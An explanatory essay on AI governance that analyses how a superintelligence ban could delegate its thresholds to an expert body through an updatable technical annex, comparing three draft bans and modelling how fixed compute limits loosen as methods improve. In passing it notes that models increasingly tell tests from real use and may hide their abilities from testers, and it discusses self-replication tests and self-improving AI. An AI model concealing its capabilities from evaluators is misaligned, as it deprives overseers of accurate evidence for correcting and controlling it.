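# Delegating the definition of superintelligence to expert bodies with updatable technical annexes

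## What it means to delegate the definition of a prohibited technology

Delegating the definition of a prohibited technology splits a ban into two parts. A legislature, or the states that join a treaty, first forbids the technology in broad terms. A smaller, faster body of specialists then sets and keeps revising the measurable limits by which a company or laboratory can tell whether its work breaks the ban. Governments already use updatable lists in this way for chemical weapons, sensitive exports and dangerous pathogens. Since 2025, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, and the two-part structure is an obvious candidate for such bans. No expert body yet has the power to define superintelligence.

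### The parts of the design

The general prohibition is a broadly worded clause that only the legislature or the treaty parties can change, and they are usually slow. The technical annex, which some statutes call a schedule, is a list or set of numbers that a quicker procedure can change. It contains the operative thresholds, the limits that determine in practice whether an activity falls under the prohibition. The expert body is the commission, panel or agency that works on the annex. The amendment procedure sets who may propose a change, what majority it needs and when it takes effect. The political check is the power of a minister, parliament or council of states to refuse changes the experts want.

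A list of prohibited technologies needs a general prohibition alongside it, because people can design around a list on its own. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. A general prohibition on its own has the opposite problem, because it leaves people unsure what it covers even when its purpose is clear. With both in place, engineers can consult the annex from day to day, and prosecutors can use the broad clause for cases that nobody thought to list. It is harder to say whether a court would convict on the broad clause alone if no threshold had been crossed.

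### Why superintelligence invites this design

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its one-sentence demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

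The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". To apply that description, an inspector at a data centre would need to know how large a margin is significant, and how many tasks a system can fail at and still meet "essentially all". The description would be even harder to apply during development, which the signatories want to stop, because it fits a finished system. The inspector would have to look at a half-trained model, or an order for chips, and judge what it was going to become.

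None of this is a defect in a petition. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the signatories to mean roughly that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He argued that making this view common knowledge does not require asking for a concrete policy, which seems right. But a statute that sends people to prison does need a concrete policy, and legislators' wording has not solved the problem. The 2026 US bill summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This threshold is far lower than the Statement's, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use meets it.

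The word "superintelligence" has also become less stable. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) notes that the order gives the new term the same scope as the old one, so the word can no longer distinguish more advanced systems from today's. The president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Courts in many countries read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning. A ban that left the term undefined would therefore depend on a word that the US government now applies to all AI.

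There is also no agreed test to fall back on. The legal paper *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) makes the general point that law cannot easily state in computational terms how much likeness to a human mind is too much. In practice, tests also become outdated as AI systems improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long each task would take a human expert. A system's score is the length of task that it finishes at least half the time. In May 2026, as Bello recounts, METR scored an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A legislature that had written that set of tasks into a statute would have had a test that could not reliably measure the newest models.

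Somebody therefore has to choose a measurable stand-in for superintelligence and replace it when it stops working. The case for delegation is that parliaments are badly suited to doing this often.

### What an annex could list

Training computation is the easiest thing to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligence development halted. An inspector can check the limit because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But better algorithms and data mean that the same number of operations yields a more capable model each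 year, so a fixed limit gradually permits what its drafters meant to forbid. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

An annex could instead name measured capabilities, which are much closer to what people fear. An entry might cover any system that can copy itself to another machine and keep running without human help. But competent testers disagree about whether models have such capabilities. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line for self-replication. Bello relates that Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Models are also getting better at telling a test from real use, so a good result may only show how a model behaves when it is observed. And a capability test can't be run until the developer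 has built at least part of the prohibited system.

The remaining option is to list forbidden kinds of research. Scher and colleagues want such a list because people can go on improving algorithms on small machines even when computation is limited. An entry might forbid work on methods that reach a given level of skill with less training computation. Such research is harder to detect than chips. Chips draw power and pass through a short supply chain, but an idea can be kept in a notebook, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. The boundary is also hard to draw, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train will generally do the same for a harmless one.

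An annex should probably combine these entries, since they fail in different circumstances. An algorithm that needs little computation gets around a computation limit, but a capability test may still detect what the resulting system can do. If a model hides its abilities from testers, the chips it used can still be counted.

### Three grades of expert power

"Let the experts decide" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in who can stop a change.

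In the weakest form of delegation, the expert body gives advice that a minister or agency head may ignore. The Advisory Board in the Sanders and Casar bill is of this type. Its members would give a new federal agency independent scientific and technical advice, and the agency would handle enforcement.

In the middle grade, the body proposes a change that takes effect unless someone with veto power blocks it. The European Union's delegated acts work this way. The European Commission changes non-essential parts of an EU law, and the change stands unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. This differs from an advisory system more than it seems to, because if a busy minister does nothing, the new threshold takes effect instead of the old one staying in place.

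In the strongest grade of delegation, the body's ruling binds without anyone's approval. AI has produced one example, in a private contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across the board. Willison (2026) traces the changing definitions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter described AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A later agreement reportedly used the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later the companies agreed new terms under which payments no longer depended on technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. He records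 no ruling by the panel, which could confirm or reject a declaration but could not open the question itself.

The formal grade of delegation does not determine who holds influence. A minister with no technical staff may approve whatever an advisory board recommends, and a body with the power to decide may hesitate to decide against a minister who controls its budget.

### One threshold from proposal to enforcement

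Suppose a country has banned superintelligence and has an expert body of the middle grade. The ban's annex forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers then publish a technique that reaches the same test results with a third of the computation, and the body's staff reproduce the result. The limit was meant to stop developers from reaching a certain level of ability, which they can now reach with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 3).

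The panel publishes a draft limit of 3 × 10²⁴ and invites comments. Developers reply that the technique works only on small models. A campaign group wants a limit of 10²⁴ to leave a margin for the next discovery. The panel keeps its number, explains why and sends the amendment to the minister, who signs it and lays it before parliament. Members have forty days to vote it down (British lawyers call this the negative procedure). Nobody calls a vote, and the new limit becomes law.

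A company had meanwhile planned a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and 5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to train it on. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That run would have been lawful under the old limit but is twice the new one. If the company goes ahead, inspectors from the regulator check its declared figure against the number of chips in the data centre and the hours they ran. A prosecutor brings the charge. In court, the judges consider whether the run exceeded the limit and whether the company had fair notice. They also consider whether the panel and the minister followed the procedure and stayed within the power that parliament gave them, but they may never have to consider whether the model would have been superintelligent.

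The minister could have chosen not to act on the draft if the panel had been only advisory. A panel with the power to decide would have bound the company to the number by voting for it, and a parliament that disliked the number would have had to amend the statute.

### Four yardsticks

Adaptability is how quickly and accurately the annex follows changes in the technology. The natural measure is the time from when specialists see that an entry is wrong to when a corrected entry takes effect. The measure should include corrections to entries that cover harmless work as well as to those that omit dangerous work.

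A regulatory body is captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates, or a government or faction, instead of the public. How well it resists capture depends on who appoints and pays its members and who supplies their information. AI companies' own safety thresholds show why this matters. Anthropic once set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, by Bello's account, the company acknowledged that a new model met this description on "a very literal reading", but maintained that it fell short of the intended level of risk. In May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but outsiders have little way to tell a justified correction from a convenient one when the company that benefits also writes the threshold.

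A threshold is legitimate if the people bound by it have good reason to accept it, even when they think the number is wrong. Elected oversight, published reasons and a way to challenge the result all help establish legitimacy. In a treaty, legitimacy is also a concern for states with no seat on the expert body.

Legal certainty means that people can find out beforehand whether what they plan to do is a crime. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* includes a demanding version of this among its criteria for a good definition: a developer should be able to tell whether a model falls under the rules before deploying it, and ideally before building it. Computation limits do well on this criterion because a company can calculate in advance how much computation it will use, while capability limits do badly. The same review lists both flexibility and precision as criteria and warns of trade-offs between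 criteria. The example above shows such a trade-off, since the limit changed after the company had planned its training run around it.

### Why the evidence comes from other regimes

No expert body on superintelligence has ever existed, so none can be assessed against these criteria. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for a similar institution, one that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", though Bello observes that states have not collectively defined those thresholds.

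The effort to define autonomous weapons is the closest international precedent for defining a contested AI technology, and it is not encouraging. Governments have discussed these weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, for more than ten years, since 2017 through a group of governmental experts that works by consensus. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments still have no agreed definition. Delegates disagree over whether it should include the word "lethal" and whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' interests in how broad any future rules will be. Moving a definition into an annex would change who argues about those interests and under what voting rule, but it would not remove them.

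The remaining evidence comes from older regimes, such as the chemical weapons schedules, export control lists and pathogen lists, and from the court cases and parliamentary records that delegated rules have produced. Findings about how long members take to agree, who lobbies them and how much delegation judges will tolerate have a fair chance of applying to AI, because they concern institutions. The pace of amendment is a less reliable guide. A listed nerve agent remains the same molecule, but a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so a revision schedule that was adequate for chemicals could be much too slow for AI.

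## What the draft superintelligence bans say about who sets the thresholds

Three drafts are detailed enough to compare: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty; the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026; and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress later that month. Each would forbid superintelligence in broad terms and then rely on things that are easier to observe. The treaty leaves the choice of those things to the governments of two great powers, the UK bill to a single minister, and the American bill mostly to Congress itself. None of them gives an independent expert body the final decision. The drafts are good evidence of what their drafters wanted, but because none is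 in force, we can't tell from them how promptly anyone would revise a threshold.

### Three definitions

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Their treaty would stop development well short of that, before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research, because they fear such a system could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. The treaty uses the definition to explain its purpose and regulates development through limits on computation and research.

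Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would fall outside it if it posed no threat to the state. A much narrower system that could disable police networks might qualify. No minister could alter section 3 by regulation, so changing it would take a new Act of Parliament.

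The American definition has two alternative parts, and the first changed before the bill reached Congress. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary that Sanders and Casar issued covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), so an AI that only matches people no longer meets this part of the definition. The other part covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

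The sponsors could make that correction in under three weeks because the first version was not yet law. Once the definition is in a statute, the same edit must pass both houses of Congress and, normally, be signed by the president.

### Precursors

A definition of the finished system is hard to apply during development, so both national bills also cover precursors, which are things a developer would need or produce on the way to superintelligence. Most of the argument about who sets the thresholds is about these precursors.

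ControlAI's draft has three kinds of precursor. Precursor resources are inputs that officials can measure by quantity. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely if achieved. The Home Secretary, the minister for policing and security, specifies the entries by regulation, but the draft requires six of them. The resources must include computing power. The skills must include attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The accelerants must include automated AI research. The Home Secretary may add entries to all three lists but cannot leave out any of these six.

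Unlike the other two, the draft has no cap on training computation. It instead monitors computing power by requiring suppliers that the Home Secretary designates to keep a register of who receives how much and for what purpose. Any supplier must also report a suspected offence. A developer could legally run a training job of any size, provided that the resulting model did not become materially better at a listed skill.

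The American bill defines the precursors to superintelligence in the statute itself. According to Reason, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In September, the sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason therefore argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, which seems a fair reading of the bill and the sponsors' statement.

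The word "greatly" poses a different problem because it sets a threshold without giving a number. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could debate whether a doubling is great enough. Unless the new federal department set a figure by rule, prosecutors and juries would have to decide case by case. Leaving a threshold out of both the statute and the annex therefore still delegates the decision, but to people with less technical help than an expert body would have.

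ControlAI's draft defines the same activity by how much people remain in charge. It treats research as automated when AI systems carry out a substantial part of it with "material autonomy". They have that autonomy if they shape the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay lawful by having its staff sign off each stage. One would expect an annex to settle whether a signature given without careful review counts as approval, but the draft leaves this to the courts.

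### From a test score to a prison sentence

The thresholds in ControlAI's draft work more indirectly than those in many regulatory schemes, where exceeding a threshold is itself the offence.

Suppose the Home Secretary's regulations name a set of hacking tests and treat a 20-point rise between one model and the next as a sign of material improvement. A company's new model scores 25 points more than its last one. Under section 13(3), this result is evidence of a material improvement, but it is not conclusive. The court has to decide whether a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in hacking skill. The company might call a witness to testify that the test questions had leaked into the training data, so the model had memorised answers without becoming better at hacking.

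If the court finds that the improvement was material, the company is presumed under section 8 to have run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to do so. The prosecution must still prove recklessness, meaning that the company ignored the risk or went ahead where a reasonable developer would not have. The regulations must also prescribe precautions, including filtering training data. If the company skipped a prescribed filter, and the lapse had a material connection with the risk, that failure establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Reckless development carries a sentence of up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order the model forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

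Developers who improve a listed skill on purpose are in a worse position, because activities designed to materially improve such a skill count as activities designed to facilitate superintelligence, and a benevolent motive is no defence. On its face, this rule covers a security firm that trains a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, if the model can break in without meaningful human direction.

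A good argument for treating thresholds only as evidence is that a developer can't rule out prosecution by stopping at 19 points, and a badly chosen test does less damage when the defence can challenge it in court. But a developer also can't look up the limit and know that it is complying, which matters a good deal when the maximum sentence is life in prison. The draft would also have experts testify in court instead of sitting on a standing committee. They would be arguing for whichever side hired them, about a model that already exists.

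### Who can change the numbers

Sobel's bill creates no independent expert body. The Home Secretary must "have regard to" the best available scientific evidence when writing the precautions, but the draft does not specify who should provide it. Another clause lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement, but not the writing of thresholds, to a public authority. The Home Secretary remains responsible for whatever the authority does.

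Parliament has more control over the categories than over the numbers. Adding a skill or an accelerant requires the affirmative procedure, so both houses would have to vote for it. The evaluation methods, test thresholds and precautions fall under the negative procedure, the default in section 39, so they become law unless a vote annuls them. Most of the proof in the invented case above came from matters under the negative procedure, although ControlAI probably meant the two procedures as a sensible division between large decisions and small ones. The Home Secretary would also set the fine for breaking the precautions, and the draft gives no upper limit.

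The main safeguard is what ControlAI calls the precautionary assessment. Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament the threat models behind them, how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk, and why the package is considered adequate but no stricter than necessary. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months, which is fast by the standards of legislation. Outsiders would also have published reasoning to criticise, which helps against capture. However, the Home Secretary could easily satisfy the duty to review with a letter confirming that nothing has changed, and the draft has no independent panel to object.

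The Home Secretary also has a quicker power that does not depend on the lists. The minister may order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if the minister reasonably believes that one of its systems has reached, or is approaching, a skill level that poses a material risk to national security. The company need not have broken any rule. In effect, the minister would be setting a threshold for one company on the day of the order, without telling it beforehand where the threshold lay. The order must give the grounds and the evidence, and renewing it requires a statement to Parliament. Disobeying it carries up to two years in prison.

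Scher and colleagues took the opposite view of technical staff and gave their treaty a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. Above it is an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members. Governments could change the computation limits during negotiations or after the treaty takes effect. The drafters kept the council small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. Even with only these two members, a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could block changes to the limits if the council works by agreement, since each would have a veto. Every other country would live under limits that two governments set. Adding members would give more countries a say but make each revision harder.

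The treaty also shows why revising an annex takes more than editing one figure. The idea of capping computation by treaty is older than this text, and a draft along those lines circulated in 2023, but Scher and colleagues use several limits that depend on each other. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If it achieves half of that in practice, 16 of them manage 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, and the time needed to reach each limit is:

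10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the lower limit in two weeks but would need years to reach the upper limit, where the ban begins. If the council cut the upper limit to 10²³ FLOP because algorithms had improved, the same cluster would reach it in under five months. The council would have to reduce the chip allowance as well, which would give inspectors many more small owners to find. Diplomats would need technical staff to warn them of this before they voted.

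The experts in the American bill would only advise a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and destroy any superintelligence. The summary mentions no power to adjust the definition. The department's real discretion would be over a different group of systems. Stan reports that the bill would immediately pause work on AI trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, so it would decide through its charter rules what most advanced developers could do.

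A president who disliked the scheme might be tempted to leave the department's posts empty, but doing so would prolong the pause.

The American pause is also looser than the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would ban training a new model at either scale, but the pause would not cover it. In Britain, legality would depend on what the model could do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

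S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up federal testing of advanced AI without banning superintelligence. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the Energy Secretary could replace this definition with a rule, but only if Congress approved it. This process is slower than the British negative procedure, but it resembles a technical annex much more than a definition that only a new statute can change does.

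| | Treaty draft (Scher and colleagues) | UK bill (ControlAI) | US bill (Sanders and Casar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that matter in practice | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP banned; 10²² to 10²⁴ monitored | Material improvement in a listed skill; automated AI research | Six precursor traits; pause at 10²⁵ operations |
| Who writes them | Executive Council, with a technical body | Home Secretary | Congress; the new department writes the charter rules |
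| Role of experts | Technical body coordinates limits and checks | No standing body; witnesses in court | Board advises the department |
| Who can block a change | The US or China, if the council works by agreement | Parliament, by annulling most regulations or refusing to approve new skills and accelerants | Either house of Congress, or the president by veto, for the definition |
| Speed | Changeable in force, with few parties needed | Review at least every six months; emergency orders at once | New statute for the definition; pause lasts until the department is ready |
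| Penalty | Sanctions and visa bans; disruption of development if needed | Up to life in prison; fines up to 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

### Reception in London and Washington

Sobel introduced the UK bill through a Ten Minute Rule motion (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026), which gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills may get no further than a title and a summary, and Parallel Parliament, a legislation tracker, warns that a full text may not exist at this stage. ControlAI's draft is therefore a guide to the bill, and any version Sobel tables later could differ from it. The UK Parliament calendar lists 22 private members' bills for second reading, the first full debate on a bill, in the Commons on 13 November, but Sobel's is not among them. Private members' bills very rarely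 become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel wants the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority and to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

The government declined to back the bill on the day he introduced it and was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. A minister had given the Lords a fuller account of official thinking the year before, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. The minister said that there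 was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence, that the government must take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already regulated AI. These reasons for not having a ban, or not having one yet, would apply equally to a bill with an expert commission, so the refusal reveals little about what ministers think of delegated thresholds.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

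The American bill has some support inside the industry, including from current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judges it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Reason reports that Casar later proposed, in November, a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might vote for it. The present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A law that banned only recursive self-improvement would need a definition, and somebody would have to decide how much of the work an AI may do before the improvement counts as its own.

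## Why a fixed definition ages, and what delegation costs in theory

How quickly a fixed limit on training computation loosens depends on how fast training methods improve. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t years a fixed limit T permits what would have taken

T × gᵗ

operations at the start. Suppose g is 3. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP then allows the equivalent of 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years, because 3 to the power 2.1 is roughly 10. To hold capability constant, somebody would have to divide the limit by 3 every year, to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

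### How fast a computation limit ages

Nobody knows g precisely. The newest published estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four earlier ones into a gain of about 2.5 times a year. It mainly concerns the computation needed to run a model, whereas the treaty limits the computation used to train one. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, gets 60 times from a weighted average and 16 from a median.

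| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed limit permits ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 2.5 years (1.1 to 5.5) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year (0.6 to 3.3) |
| MIRI | 60× or 16× | 0.6 or 0.8 years |

The estimates are this far apart because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training computation secret, and analysts have to fit trends to a handful of models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the computation. Repeating that gain every month would imply an improvement of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

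Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about a 6-fold advantage over an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the advantage seems to keep growing with scale. If that holds for larger training runs, a panel could not divide the treaty's two limits, 10²² and 10²⁴, by the same factor each year. A successful ban would also change the rate. Some past gains came from training ever larger models, or from using a large model's output to train a small one. A cap would restrict both, which would push the rate down, while automated AI research would push it up.

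This uncertainty matters more to the case for an expert body than the speed does. If everyone knew that g was 3, Parliament or Congress could write "divide by 3 each January" into the statute and would not need a panel. But if g were actually 10, after two years that formula would permit (10 ÷ 3)², or about 11, times as much as legislators intended. If g were 2, the limit would by then be more than twice as strict as they intended.

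Lowering the annex's threshold also stops working eventually. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and at the speed assumed earlier these perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year. With g at 3, what took 10²⁴ operations at the start takes only 2.5 × 10²³ after fifteen months. From then on, the owner of such a cluster could reach the originally forbidden level within a year without inspectors noticing, whatever threshold the annex set. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that control through computation will eventually become infeasible if algorithms keep improving, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

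### How fast a capability limit ages

A capability limit doesn't loosen in this way, since a task that takes an expert 40 hours today will still be a 40-hour task under the same conditions next year. What changes is how close the best models are to the limit. METR's November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of task lengths at about 3.6 months. Between two-yearly reviews that gives

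24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2⁶·⁷ ≈ 100

so models could go from tasks of one day to tasks of a hundred days before anyone was due to look at the limit again. With annual reviews the change is about tenfold, and with the six-monthly reviews in ControlAI's draft it is about threefold. A legislature that set its limit at ten times the reach of the best current model, thinking this left plenty of room, would see new models reach it within a year. The panel would then have to enforce the limit or raise it, just as companies had the most money riding on the answer.

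The review interval can also go out of date. Tadepalli cites an earlier METR doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Anyone who chose to hold reviews every two years on that basis would have been planning for a 13-fold change between reviews.

METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current rate would shift the date on which a model crosses a limit by about four months. The choice of tasks matters far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, and found the estimates 33 times longer at an 80% success rate,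 a gap of five doublings, or a year and a half. An annex that set a limit in hours without naming the tasks and the success rate would leave out most of what determines when the ban applies.

### Rules, standards and the timing of a ban

Legislators could instead leave the number out and let judges decide whether a developer has gone too far. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the classic economic account of this choice. Officials set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts decide afterwards much of what a standard requires, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule takes more work to write because officials have to find the answer in advance, but a standard takes more work to use because each person has to predict what a court will say and each court has to work it out. The extra work of writing a rule is therefore worthwhile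 when the same question comes up often.

Take some invented figures. A numerical limit costs £20 million to research and a general standard costs £2 million. Legal advice and court time then come to £0.1 million per training run under the rule and £1 million under the standard. The rule is cheaper once there are more than

(20 − 2) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 20 runs

and if the limit has to be researched afresh every year, there must be more than 20 runs every year. Few companies train the largest models, so on cost alone the case for an annex is weaker than it looks. The better argument is about behaviour. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. With most accidents, a court can award compensation if someone guesses wrong. No court could do that after losing control of a superintelligence.

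Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong objects that a rule defined by its outcome cannot trigger until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. The lawyer wants the law to forbid precisely defined precursors instead.

The objection is overstated. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and courts already convict dangerous drivers who hit nobody. Under a standard, a court would judge the training of a model after it happened, but there may still be time before the harm. Proof would remain a serious problem, because a prosecutor would have to show that a particular model could end humanity. By then the model would exist, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy is gone. A judgment after training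 may well be too late for a ban on development.

The lawyer was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), in which TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter but not a mistake about extinction, and that companies would exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they avoid tax. The tax example seems to support the opposite conclusion, because tax codes are full of precise thresholds, and advisers are paid to arrange clients' affairs to fall just on the right side of them. Many countries have responded by adding a broad rule against artificial avoidance. This supports keeping a general prohibition as a backstop to the annex. The lawyer makes a similar point about computation limits, which companies would learn to satisfy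 while defeating their purpose.

The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, with its clear limits of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses these figures to plan its inspections, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains neither, so they are closer to a technical annex than to a ban written out in full by the treaty parties. They have lasted because the physics of a bomb doesn't change from year to year.

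### What legislators gain and risk by delegating

Political scientists usually describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, here the legislature, and an agent who acts for it. Legislators delegate partly because specialists know more and partly because a small body can act faster than two chambers. They may also want to limit their own ability to change course later. A government that sincerely supports a ban today may waver when a large employer threatens to move abroad. Similarly, governments facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates, which is one reason many have handed that decision to central banks.

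The main risk of delegation is drift, in which the expert body pursues its own aims. A standard model compares drift with the errors legislators make because they know less than the experts. Let b be the gap between the limit the experts want and the one legislators would choose if they knew as much. Let σ be the typical error when legislators set the limit alone. If the harm grows with the square of the error, legislators should delegate when b² is smaller than σ².

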